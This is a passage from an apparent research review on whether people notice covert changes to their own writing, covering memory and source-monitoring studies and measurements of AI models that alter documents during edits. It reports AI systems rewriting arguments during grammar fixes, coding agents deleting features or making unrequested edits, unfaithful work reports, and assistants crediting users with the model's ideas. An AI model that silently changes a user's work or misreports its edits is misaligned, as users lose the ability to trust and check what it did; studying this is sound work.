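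An experiment with people's own documents could show how often users notice substitutions without mentioning them. An assistant would replace some passages in each document and leave others untouched, except in a control group, whose documents would come back unaltered. Before anyone mentioned substitution, half of the users would have to say, passage by passage, whether the wording was theirs. The other half could object whenever they liked. Paying for correct answers and deducting money for false alarms would give people a reason to speak up without rewarding guesswork.

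If the questions raised the detection rate but left the false alarm rate low, that would favour the sceptics, although a question can also prompt people to search their memory for the first time. Researchers could test whether people had already noticed by measuring their pupils as they read, before any question appeared. If both rates rose, the questions would mainly have made people suspicious. If neither changed, most of the silent users had probably noticed nothing. Grassi and colleagues came closest to this design, but they asked about individual pairs only after revealing the swaps, and the photographs were not the participants' own work.

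## Whether the findings carry over to work people made themselves

Someone who has written a page has spent far longer with it than participants spent with the photographs, and usually knows its subject too, so they should find a changed passage easier to catch. Research on witness statements tests this most directly, because researchers secretly make small changes to the person's own text.

### Altered witness statements

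In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) showed 101 people, nearly all students, a short film in which a man at a bus stop asks a woman out and attacks her when she refuses. Participants typed an account of what they had seen, with no time limit, then saved and printed it. An experimenter secretly opened the file from another computer, changed up to four details, and saved it under the same name in the same place. For example, a bystander's brown hair might become red, or the attacker might push the victim to the ground instead of into the bus stop.

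In three experiments, participants returned to their statements after less than half an hour, after two days or after about a month. They read the statements and then answered questions about ten details, including the altered ones.

| Delay | People | Altered details | Caught at the time | Caught at the time or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 29 | 82 | 74% | 89% |
| 48 hours | 40 | 108 | 75% | 88% |
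| About a month | 32 | 78 | 37% | 54% |

For the two shorter delays, these rates are well above those for faces and attitudes. Participants were not objecting at random, since they wrongly suspected only 23 unaltered details across all three experiments, or about 4% if we count the six unaltered details in each interview.

The drop after a month is somewhat smaller than the table suggests. For that experiment, the researchers replaced an alteration that most people had noticed with a subtler one, in which the bystanders walked away with their bikes instead of riding off as they had in the film. Participants noticed this 10% of the time. On the three details that the researchers altered in every experiment, participants noticed the change at the time in about 76%, 70% and 47% of cases.

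Even the 75% is probably too high for a document that an assistant hands back. The interviewer brought up each altered detail, for instance by mentioning that the statement described the victim's build as normal and then asking for an estimate of her weight. The 75% includes objections that people raised only after this kind of prompt, which a user would not get. Participants could also check the statement against their memory of the film, so they did not need to remember their own sentences. A user has similar help when an assistant changes a date or a result they know, but much less when it changes the emphasis of an argument.

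Sagana and colleagues summarise two older experiments in which people gave spoken accounts and a researcher wrote them down with changes. In the first, participants knew they were looking for mistakes. They caught 72% of the changes when they read the statement aloud themselves, but only 15% when the experimenter read it to them. People who check a draft by having software read it aloud may miss changes in the same way. In the second, participants caught 55% of the changes after a day and 27.5% after two weeks. The higher rates for typed statements fit the idea that people notice changes more easily in something they wrote down, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

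People seem to notice changes far less when their "own work" is only a mark on a scale. Cochran (*Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, 2015) had students watch an online slideshow of a wallet theft and answer ten questions about it, such as how tall the thief was, on 15-point scales. The program later showed them their answers, three of which it had moved by four points. It told half the students that the answers were their own and the other half that they were someone else's.

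Of the 165 people in the analysis, seven (4%) mentioned anything related to the alterations when asked whether something had seemed odd. The figure rises to 36% if it includes everyone who found anything odd or who picked the study's true purpose from four options. That is certainly too high, because a quarter of people would pick the right purpose by guessing. Both figures also combine the two groups. When participants answered the questions again at the end of the session, they changed 61% of their altered answers and 41% of their unaltered ones. About four in five of the changes to altered answers were towards the false version.

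The difference between writing sentences and clicking on a scale may explain some of the gap. But much of it may come from the questioning, since Cochran asked about oddities only at the end and in general terms, while the witnesses were asked about each altered detail.

### Words typed or spoken a moment earlier

In a 2010 experiment by Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, skilled typists typed words while a program secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. When asked about mistakes, the typists relied on the screen, taking credit for the program's corrections and blame for its errors. Yet they slowed down after their own mistakes, including those the program had corrected, and not after the inserted ones. This is a clear case of covert detection. Some part of the process controlling their typing registered what they had really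 typed, but they did not use that information when they said who had made the error.

*Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar experiment with speech. Swedish speakers took a Stroop test, in which people see colour words and name the colour each is printed in. They heard themselves through a headset that muffled outside sound. During the test, the researchers recorded each person saying "grey" and "green", which sound alike in Swedish. Later, when the person said one of these words, the headset played the recording of the other. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

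The analysis covers 155 swaps among 78 people. When the recording began almost exactly as the person spoke, participants showed some sign of noticing in 32% of cases, usually only a vague suspicion. They noticed more swaps when the timing was less precise. In 85% of the swaps that went unnoticed, people accepted the inserted word as their own. Some repeated it when the question appeared, and others corrected a mistake they had not made. After trials without a swap, they reported their own word correctly 99.4% of the time, so inattention can't explain the result.

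These speakers had felt their mouths form one word and still believed they had said another. So having just produced something does little to protect people from a convincing false version of it. But neither experiment required people to compose much. The task determined which word was right, the person had no reason to remember it for more than a few seconds, and a slip of the tongue or finger was a likely explanation for a mismatch. A writer who finds an unfamiliar argument in a report can't explain it as a slip so easily.

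### People's own arguments under another name

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested whether people recognise their own writing when someone else appears to have written it. They gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems. For each, participants chose one of five answers and typed a reason. Immediately afterwards, they saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument from "another participant", and they could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the reminder was false, and the answer and argument attributed to the other participant were really their own.

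When the researchers described the trick at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, but only 32% of those, or about 17% of all participants, could say which problem it had affected. The results of a second experiment with 174 people were similar: 46% said they had noticed, and about 18% of all participants could also name the problem. The true rate probably lies between the share who said they noticed and the share who could name the problem, since a leading question encourages people to say yes, while someone may notice a trick and then forget where it happened. Promising half of the second group that they would be paid whatever they answered made no significant difference, so fear of losing their pay did not keep people quiet.

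The low rates suggest that people do not easily recognise their own writing, since participants saw their own words, unchanged, minutes after typing them. Still, explanations of a simple logic problem tend to be similar, so people could reasonably mistake their own for someone else's. Workers earning 70 cents for about ten minutes also had little reason to take their time. A distinctive paragraph from a report should be easier to recognise. Understanding the problem also seems to help. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved it said they noticed, compared with 41% of those who had not.

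The experiments mainly tested how people judged these arguments. Participants who hadn't noticed the trick rejected their own argument 56% of the time in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They were good critics, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones in the first experiment. But when the second group had written their reasons, most had kept the answer that first came to mind, whether it was right or wrong.

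Besides hiding a change, a false report might therefore lead users to read a rewritten argument less critically, because they think it is their own rather than an AI's. But who they think wrote it can't be the whole explanation. The false reminder also put participants on the opposite side of the question, and people examine an argument harder when they disagree with its conclusion. If disagreement matters most, users are most likely to miss worse reasoning when the rewrite keeps their conclusion.

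### What writing with AI adds

Studies of AI writing have mostly looked at a milder situation, in which people know that a model wrote some of the text. These studies can't be used to estimate how often people would notice an undisclosed replacement. But they do test whether the text sounds like them, which many users would rely on when checking a returned document.

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to produce texts where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants wrote some of these alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted to include, an OpenAI model wrote a draft, and they edited it to match their own style. The researchers compared the texts using a program trained to recognise writing by the same author.

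By this measure, editing shifted the drafts towards the participant's own style more than towards other people's, so people were adding something personal. The edited drafts were still much closer to AI writing than to anything the participant had written alone. Yet participants rated them as just as representative of their style as their unassisted work. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the program's measurements (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

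Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may overlook traces of AI style because they look for well-known signs, such as em dashes and the word "delve", or the program may count features that people don't consider part of their style. On either explanation, a paragraph can feel right to a user and still have much of the model's style, so that feeling is poor evidence that nobody has rewritten it. The measurements may also have made the edited drafts look less like the person's own writing than they were, because each person's reference samples were two texts written for different tasks.

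Participants did report correcting factual content in about 31% of the edited documents, and one changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Nobody counted the errors they missed, so the 31% isn't a detection rate either. But together with the witness experiments, it suggests that users will catch a wrong fact more readily than a change of voice.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI offers suggestions while someone is still writing. They asked 19 people to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3, a 2020 model, offered to complete their sentences. The researchers had instructed it to favour one side. Afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions in an earlier experiment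 with the same kind of assistant.

In those logs, the median person writing with the assistant accepted 28 words of a 112-word essay, and people using it wrote more about the topics it favoured than a control group did. Suggestions could also influence people who rejected them. Two interviewees wanted to argue against what the assistant had proposed, and so wrote about its topic anyway.

The writers felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. Bhat and colleagues conclude that the writers did not notice the assistant's influence, but the interviews are more mixed. One participant thought the suggestions had an agenda. Another noticed that the text had moved away from a neutral starting point and was content with that. A third denied being influenced, because they had rejected some suggestions. Some of these thoughts may not have occurred to the participants until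 the replay.

Two participants also said they read each suggestion in full for the first few sentences, then began accepting suggestions without reading to the end. Users who come to trust an assistant may read returned documents the same way, and remembering their own text well won't help them notice changes to a passage they never read.

The logs came from an experiment that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023. According to Bhat and colleagues, that experiment and others like it found that opinionated autocomplete changed the views people expressed in their essays and the views they held afterwards, often without their noticing. This resembles the drift towards altered survey answers, except that these writers had chosen to accept the suggested words.

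Silence about an AI's part in a text is hard to interpret, because people may leave it out even when they know about it. In an older study, Draxler and colleagues found that people did not feel they owned text they knew an AI had written for them, but generally did not name the AI as an author. They called this the "AI ghostwriter effect".

### An experiment on denied rewrites

None of these experiments had an AI rewrite someone's own text, deny having done so and leave the person to notice. The witness experiments come closest, but there a human changed single facts, and nobody told the participants that their statements were unchanged.

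A variant of the experiment proposed earlier, on people who notice but stay silent, could test this directly. People would write about ten paragraphs on a subject they know well, and an assistant would put the document into a house format the next day. In four groups, the assistant would also rewrite one randomly chosen paragraph. The groups would differ in what the assistant said about its work and in whether the original was on the screen:

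| The assistant's statement | Original shown beside the new version | Original hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed only the formatting" (false) | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| "I also reworded some of the text" (true) | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The true statement must not identify which paragraph changed, or participants would have nothing to detect. Two control groups, one with the original visible and one with it hidden, would get back a document with new formatting and no rewriting. They would read the statement that only the formatting had changed, which would be true for them. Their responses would give the false alarm rate.

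All participants would approve the document or send it back with comments, then answer the questions about each paragraph. The researchers would explain the experiment and return the originals only afterward. A detection would count only if the person identified the right paragraph.

Comparing groups 2 and 4 would show how much difference the assistant's statement makes to people relying on memory. But the true statement also acts as a warning, so a gap between the groups could mean that the denial lowers detection, that the warning raises it, or both. Adding a group that reads only "Your document is ready" would help separate these effects. It would also be worth changing a fact in half of the rewritten paragraphs and only the wording in the other half, because people seem to handle these two kinds of change differently.

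The number of participants depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they expect 10% detection in group 2 and 30% in group 4, with one judgment per person. The usual formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² ÷ (0.30 − 0.10)² ≈ 62

Here 0.20 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance threshold of 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The four main groups and the two controls together require 372 people.

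Other assumptions would require more people. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 per group. If people catch changes to their own work about as often as the witnesses did, the relevant comparison might be between 50% and 70%, which takes 93 per group. Testing whether a visible original cancels the effect of a denial is harder, because it means comparing two differences. If detection were 80% with the original visible, whatever the assistant said, and 10% or 30% with it hidden, depending on whether the assistant denied the change, each of the four groups would need about 120 people.

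Rewriting several paragraphs per person would save less than it appears to. Wu's results suggest that some people check everything and others check nothing, so researchers would learn less from ten judgments by one person than from one judgment by each of ten people. People also become more watchful after they first catch a change, which is why Lind and colleagues discarded all of a person's later trials.

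## Whether people remember which words and ideas were theirs

A user who no longer has the original can check a returned document only against memory. This includes source memory, which is memory for who produced what. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by having people produce ideas together and later asking them who thought of each one.

### How people judge where a memory came from

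The usual explanation is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). On this account, people infer where a memory came from based on what it contains and what they expect memories of that kind to be like, because the memory doesn't include a record of its source.

In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell describe the features people use to judge where a memory came from. These features include what they saw or heard, where and when it happened, what they felt, and what mental work they were doing. Memories of imagined things usually have less visual detail than memories of things people saw, but more traces of deliberate thought. Those traces matter most for a writer, because someone who remembers struggling to phrase a sentence will reasonably conclude that they wrote it.

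People make most of these judgments quickly and without much thought, but they may reason more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, a user might realise that they didn't write a paragraph because it cites a report they have never read.

People make more errors about who produced something when two sources produce similar material, or when they are distracted or in a hurry. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports experiments in which both similarity and distraction affected how readily people took others' answers for their own. An AI's rewrite of a paragraph is about as similar to the original as another source's work could be, since it has the same topic, place in the document and typeface, and often many of the same words. People can also mistake the ease of reading something for a sign that they produced it, as Zindulka, Goller and colleagues note in *The AI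 Memory Gap* (2026), and language models write very fluently.

People also tend to remember the meaning of a sentence better than its wording. Johnson and Mitchell describe a 1973 experiment in which people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor. They often remembered hearing that he broke it. An assistant that spells out what a user only implied could therefore write a sentence that matches the user's memory at least as well as the original does.

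### Claiming other people's ideas

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy ran the first experiments on cryptomnesia in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to list only the examples they had given, and then to think of some that nobody had mentioned. According to a summary by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014), 75% of the students listed at least one example that was someone else's, and 70% offered at least one old example as new. Each student gave many answers, so the share of plagiarised answers was much lower, at 3 to 9% according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

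The method probably inflated the errors in the first of those lists. Students had to write down as many examples as they had originally given. Hollins, Lange and colleagues point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016) that people who have to reach a set number may fill the last lines with answers they doubt.

People also claim a machine's answers as their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had, although this may be due more to the puzzles than to the computer.

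*When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005) tested how working on someone else's idea affects people's memory of whose idea it was. Participants in groups thought up creative ideas, such as unusual uses for everyday objects. They then suggested improvements to a quarter of the group's ideas, imagined and rated another quarter, heard a third quarter again, and did not revisit the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. Improving and imagining ideas helped them equally to recall their own, but only improving led them to claim more of other people's ideas.

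Offering a reward didn't prevent plagiarism. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) reports that when researchers repeated the experiment with a payment for avoiding it, nobody earned the money, and 75% of participants still included at least one idea that wasn't theirs when listing their own.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, say that improving someone else's idea once can triple the rate at which people later claim it as their own, and that improving it twice can raise the rate up to 13-fold. In one of their experiments, which Elliman summarises, the absolute rates were still low. People claimed 8.8% of the ideas by others that they had improved, 3.3% of those they had imagined and 3.1% of those they had heard again.

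Improving someone else's idea takes much the same mental work as having one, so people who remember the work may conclude that the idea was theirs. This explanation of cryptomnesia, from the source monitoring framework, fits the evidence better than the theory that people claim whatever comes to mind most strongly. Imagining an idea strengthened people's memory as much as improving it did, but did not lead them to claim it. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, also judges the framework the most plausible account.

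Later experiments tested other explanations. People who imagined ideas that someone else had already improved did not claim them as their own more often, even though improved ideas are richer in detail. Telling people that judges had rated an idea highly did not affect whether they later recalled it as their own. Perfect and Stark then tested whether people claim ideas because they have adapted them to their own lives. Students improved some ideas for their own use and others for someone over 65, and a week later they claimed both kinds about equally often.

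These experiments were small, with 27 and 29 students, but errors were common. In the first experiment, more than a third of the improved ideas that students listed as their own were someone else's. In the second, about two in five were. Other group members had produced three quarters of the ideas, so students had many opportunities to claim one that wasn't theirs.

Suppose an assistant rewrites a paragraph while formatting a user's report. Believing the paragraph is still their own, the user shortens a sentence, fixes a clumsy phrase and adds an example. A week later, the user correctly remembers working on the paragraph, but can't tell from this memory that they were editing the assistant's text. The more they polished it, the more it will feel like theirs. This example goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because participants in these experiments recalled short ideas and did not reread whole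 paragraphs.

People also attribute their own ideas to others, so wanting credit does not fully explain their mistakes. Most of these experiments could not detect this error because they asked people only for their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs and later recall either their own ideas or their partner's. Participants included their own ideas when recalling their partner's more often than they included their partner's when recalling their own. In an earlier experiment with pairs, the same was true of ideas that nobody had improved, but the opposite was true of ideas that participants had improved. When users look for substitutions, mistaking the assistant's sentences for their own lowers their detection rate, and mistaking their own sentences for the assistant's raises their false alarm rate.

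### An experiment with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested 184 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They first came up with five ideas for each problem, in a few keywords, and then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas.

Participants had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, for half the ideas and half the sentences. Each participant worked in all four combinations: with the chatbot for both the idea and the sentence, for only the idea, for only the sentence, or for neither. When the chatbot was available, they had to paste text from it and could edit that text only by deleting; otherwise, they had to type everything themselves.

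About six days later, participants saw 60 sentences, 40 of their own from the first session and 20 new ones. They had not known there would be a memory test, and fewer than 10% guessed it even at the start of the second session. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and answered the same question about the wording. The original keywords were not on the screen.

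| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written their own sentence about an idea from the chatbot, they were less accurate than chance at identifying where the idea came from, and said that more than six in ten of these ideas were their own. This resembles the effect of improving another person's idea, since participants developed the chatbot's idea by writing the sentence.

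The closest match to a rewritten paragraph is a sentence the chatbot wrote about a participant's own idea. For a fifth of these sentences, participants wrongly said they had written them alone. They also wrongly gave the AI some of the credit for 36% of the ideas behind the sentences, which were entirely their own.

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people remember sources better if they use AI either throughout a task or not at all. A simpler explanation may be that participants who had forgotten the details assumed that an idea and the sentence expressing it came from the same source. They would then be right whenever the sources matched and wrong whenever they differed, even if their memory was equally good in both cases.

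The 20 unfamiliar sentences are relevant because substitution also shows people text they have never seen on a subject they have worked on. Participants said they remembered working on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about their own problems and 18% of those about problems they had never been given. The 39% is surprisingly high given that the researchers had made those sentences distinctive by including a proper name. One proposed cleaning the oceans with genetically modified "AquaClean" kelp.

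### What "95% lower odds" means

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of correctly identifying the source of an idea were 95% lower when the idea came from AI and the participant wrote the sentence. Participants were still correct 37.7% of the time in these cases, because a 95% fall in odds is a smaller fall in accuracy.

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

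- For ideas and sentences that participants produced alone, the odds were 92.4 ÷ 7.6, or about 12.2.
- For AI ideas with the participant's own sentence, they were 37.7 ÷ 62.3, or about 0.61.

The odds were 95% lower, since 0.61 divided by 12.2 is 0.05. Accuracy fell by 54.7 percentage points, which is still a very large drop.

The two measures differ most when accuracy starts out high, because a few extra mistakes then change the odds a great deal. In the same comparison, the odds of correctly remembering the source of the sentence were 65% lower, but accuracy fell by only 12.5 points, from 91.5% to 79.0%.

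### Confidence in the wrong answer

When participants estimated their scores at the end of the test, they were only mildly overconfident. Their estimates were on average 1.12 times their actual scores for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences. For example, someone who got 60% right on ideas would typically have guessed about 67%.

When participants had developed an idea from the chatbot in their own words, they rated their confidence about the idea's source at around 80 out of 100, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong. Their confidence about wording was somewhat more informative. When the AI had written sentences based on participants' own ideas, participants were about 6.5 points more confident when they were right about who wrote them. So if a user and an assistant have both worked on a passage, the user's certainty that "I wrote this" is some evidence about who worded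 it, but very little about whose idea it was.

### Separating memory from guessing

A correct answer does not prove that someone remembered, because there were two options and someone who guessed would be right half the time. Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates how likely each one is. First, a participant either recognises a sentence or does not. If they do, they either remember its source or guess, and the guess may be biased towards "AI" or towards "on my own".

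Call the probability of remembering the source *s*, and the probability of guessing "AI" when the source is forgotten *g*. For the sentences they recognise, participants will then be correct at these rates:

- on AI material: s + (1 − s) × g
- on their own material: s + (1 − s) × (1 − g)

Adding the share of correct answers about people's own material to the share about the AI's cancels out the guesses and gives 1 + s, where s is the share of items whose source people remember. Someone who remembers nothing and always answers "on my own" will be right about all of their own material and none of the AI's. Their two rates add up to 1, so s is 0, as it should be. The calculation assumes that people remember both kinds of source equally well.

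According to the model's estimates, which are averaged over all four combinations, participants remembered the source of an idea 39% of the time. When they didn't, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time, so they were more likely to credit themselves. They remembered the source of a sentence 62% of the time and otherwise guessed "AI" 60% of the time. The model fitted the average results well but did not capture how much some sentences differed from others.

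Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people tend to credit themselves with ideas because a half-remembered idea feels like their own thought, while a polished sentence seems like something a chatbot would write. Fifty-eight percent of participants said they used style as a clue, including whether the spelling was British or American.

This makes the 62% hard to interpret, because the model's estimate of memory may include some recognition of style. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people usually identify AI writing with only 50 to 55% accuracy, far below the 80 to 90% in this experiment. But people in such tests usually judge strangers' writing, and these participants knew their own habits. Style would also be a much less useful clue if the assistant imitated the user's writing.

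### What a false report would change

Participants in this experiment always knew when they were using AI, and nobody lied to them about it. They could remember asking the chatbot for a suggestion, reading the answer and pasting it. If an assistant secretly rewrites a paragraph while formatting it, the user remembers only writing the original. They can still notice that they don't remember writing a particular sentence, but the results for the unfamiliar sentences suggest that people often miss this.

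A false report would also affect users' guesses about who wrote what. Unsure participants could answer "AI" because they knew AI had helped with half the work, but a user who believes the assistant changed only the formatting will usually assume that a half-familiar sentence is their own.

The model gives a rough idea of how much a false report could matter. With its estimates for sentences, people would correctly identify about 85% of the AI sentences they recognised (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.60). If a false report left their memory intact but made them guess "on my own" whenever they couldn't remember the source, that would fall to 62%. If it also halved their chance of remembering the source, because they never saw the assistant write anything, the figure would be 31%. Their accuracy on their own sentences would rise to 100% in both cases, so they would also make fewer false accusations. These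 figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how strongly a false report changes people's guesses.

People in the test also had to say where every sentence came from, which made them pay more attention to sources than they normally would. Elliman describes earlier experiments in which people plagiarised less when told to monitor the sources of their ideas carefully. A user rereading a report is usually thinking about its quality rather than who wrote each sentence.

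People may be better at remembering what was theirs in a report that took a week than in 40 sentences from a session of about 75 minutes. The experiments with witness statements also show that memory can work well when a change affects a fact. Still, Zindulka and colleagues recommend relying on software records of AI use rather than on memory alone.

### When an assistant credits the user

An assistant can also mislead people about authorship by giving them credit for its own ideas. Tuor (2026) calls this "attribution laundering" in *Dead Cognitions*, an essay that lists Anthropic's model Claude as a co-author. In the essay's example, a user types a vague thought and gets a reply that begins "building on your insight" and then presents a conclusion the user had not reached.

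Tuor argues that training encourages AIs to pass off their own work as the user's. People who choose between responses for training are likely to prefer the one that makes them feel clever. Users then overestimate their own contribution, find the conversation more valuable and come back. They also become less able to notice that their work has been replaced, and so do the people whose choices train the next model.

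The essay is a conceptual argument with no measurements. Tuor says the flattering reply would win "almost every time", but doesn't test this or show that such wording changes what users later remember. That effect is at least plausible, since Zindulka and colleagues' participants already leaned towards crediting themselves when they forgot where an idea came from.

The essay is also a small case study, because its text is colour-coded to show which ideas came from Tuor and which from the model. In the published prompts, Tuor corrects two of Claude's attributions. Claude had credited Tuor with finding a gap in the existing research that Claude had found, and had failed to credit Tuor with the idea of colour-coding the text. Tuor admits to still being unsure how to divide the credit, even with the whole conversation available to check.

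A small change to Zindulka and colleagues' experiment would test whether attribution laundering affects memory. The chatbot could introduce half of its suggestions with "building on your idea" and the other half neutrally. If it does, participants should claim more of the "building on your idea" suggestions as their own a week later.

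## How often assistants change users' work and misreport it

A user who suspects a change but can't remember the original clearly has to judge how likely the assistant was to make one. That depends on how often assistants change work nobody asked them to change, and on how often they misreport what they did. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Multiplying the two rates would not give the rate at which assistants change work and then deny it, because an assistant that has just rewritten a paragraph may be more or less accurate than usual in describing what it did.

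### Essays sent for a grammar check

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares how people and AI models revised the same 86 essays. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student then revised their essay after getting comments from an expert, and these revisions show what the writers themselves wanted to change. The researchers gave the first drafts to three fairly small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar edits.

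One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. In its grammar revision, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion, so the sentence no longer makes sense. The model also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

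A second student called self-driving cars more of a hindrance than a help, and wanted time and energy to go into ordinary cars and driver education instead. The student did not change that paragraph when revising the essay. When OpenAI's GPT-5 mini revised it for grammar, the model limited the verdict to "the near term" and added a recommendation to test the technology further. Someone skimming the result could easily miss these changes because the paragraph is still against self-driving cars.

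The researchers measured such changes across all the essays with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They then calculated the distance between each draft's list and its revision's. On one version of this measure, grammar revisions moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 when the models saw only the draft, and about three times as far, by 0.03 to 0.04, when the prompt also included the expert's comments.

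That difference weakens the claim that models change meaning even when told to fix only the grammar. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so models that received them had conflicting instructions, and some of their changes may have been attempts to follow the expert's comments. The results for "minimal" edits are even weaker evidence, because the models were asked to rewrite the essay at a similar length. An average shift also doesn't show how many of the 86 essays came back with a changed claim.

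Still, the examples show that a model asked to correct grammar can change an essay's argument. Across the different instructions, the models tended to move essays towards support for self-driving cars, while the students' own revisions went in many directions.

### Twenty edits in a row

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured unwanted changes without needing anyone to check each edit. Their test, DELEGATE-52, pairs every instruction with another that undoes it:

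1. A model receives a document, such as a charity's accounts, and splits it into a separate file for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model merges the files back into one, in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original.

A model that made no mistakes would return the original content. The program compares content and ignores harmless differences in form. In a recipe, for example, it accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but lowers the score sharply for 800 g.

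The researchers ran 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, music notation and fiction. On average, the models lost half of the content. The three strongest lost an average of about 25%, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 19%.

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits | Runs with a large loss within 2 edits | Runs with a large loss within 20 edits |
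|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

A "large loss" is a drop of at least ten points in a single round trip. These drops account for more than 80% of the damage the three models did. For someone who hands over a document once, the figures after two edits are more useful than the 25%. After two edits, most documents were nearly intact, but between one in 15 and one in seven had a large loss.

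The kind of damage also affects how easy it is to notice. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into content they kept. Counting the entries in a set of accounts would reveal a missing entry but not a changed amount.

Python code was the main exception. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models had kept it at least 98% intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Longer documents fared worse. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) but 60% of those ten times as long.

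These figures probably overstate the risk in routine formatting. Many of the tasks involved reorganising a whole document, which caused more damage than local changes, and nobody looked at the documents between edits. The models also date from March 2026 or earlier. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, preserved only 15% of the content after 20 edits, so newer models may well do much better. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools for editing files directly, which should have removed the need to retype everything. All four did slightly worse with the tools, although these were basic compared with those in commercial products.

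### Code with nothing to fix

In DELEGATE-52, the models damaged documents while attempting difficult tasks. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) examined what happens when there is nothing to fix. Wynter gave coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves) 30 small additions to open-source projects and told them to review each addition, fix any problems it introduced and keep the changes minimal. Five of the additions were correct.

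Three Claude models each worked on those five additions five times, for 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 edited the code unnecessarily in 64% of its runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in all of them. Fable 5.1, the largest of the three, edited the code in 80% of its runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%.

The instruction partly explains this, since an agent told to fix problems may assume there are some. In another set of runs, the agents were told to fix only what an external checking program reported. The program reported nothing on the correct additions, and the agents left all of them alone. But these agents had both a narrower instruction and an empty report, so we can't tell which prevented the edits. Five additions is also a small sample, and Wynter's company sells the checking program.

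The other 25 additions contained planted defects. Without the checker, Fable 5.1 got rid of the defects in 44 of 125 runs by removing the feature, usually by deleting a new file. If it had then reported only that the defects were gone, the report would have been true, but the user would not have been told that the feature was gone too.

### What coding agents say they did

To find false reports, researchers need a record of what the assistant did. Coding agents leave such a record, and *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to log their work publicly. It includes the developers' messages, the agent's replies, and the commands and edits in between.

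Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 500 of these sessions and took from each, where they could, one report of what the agent had done and found. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the records, and another checked the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it.

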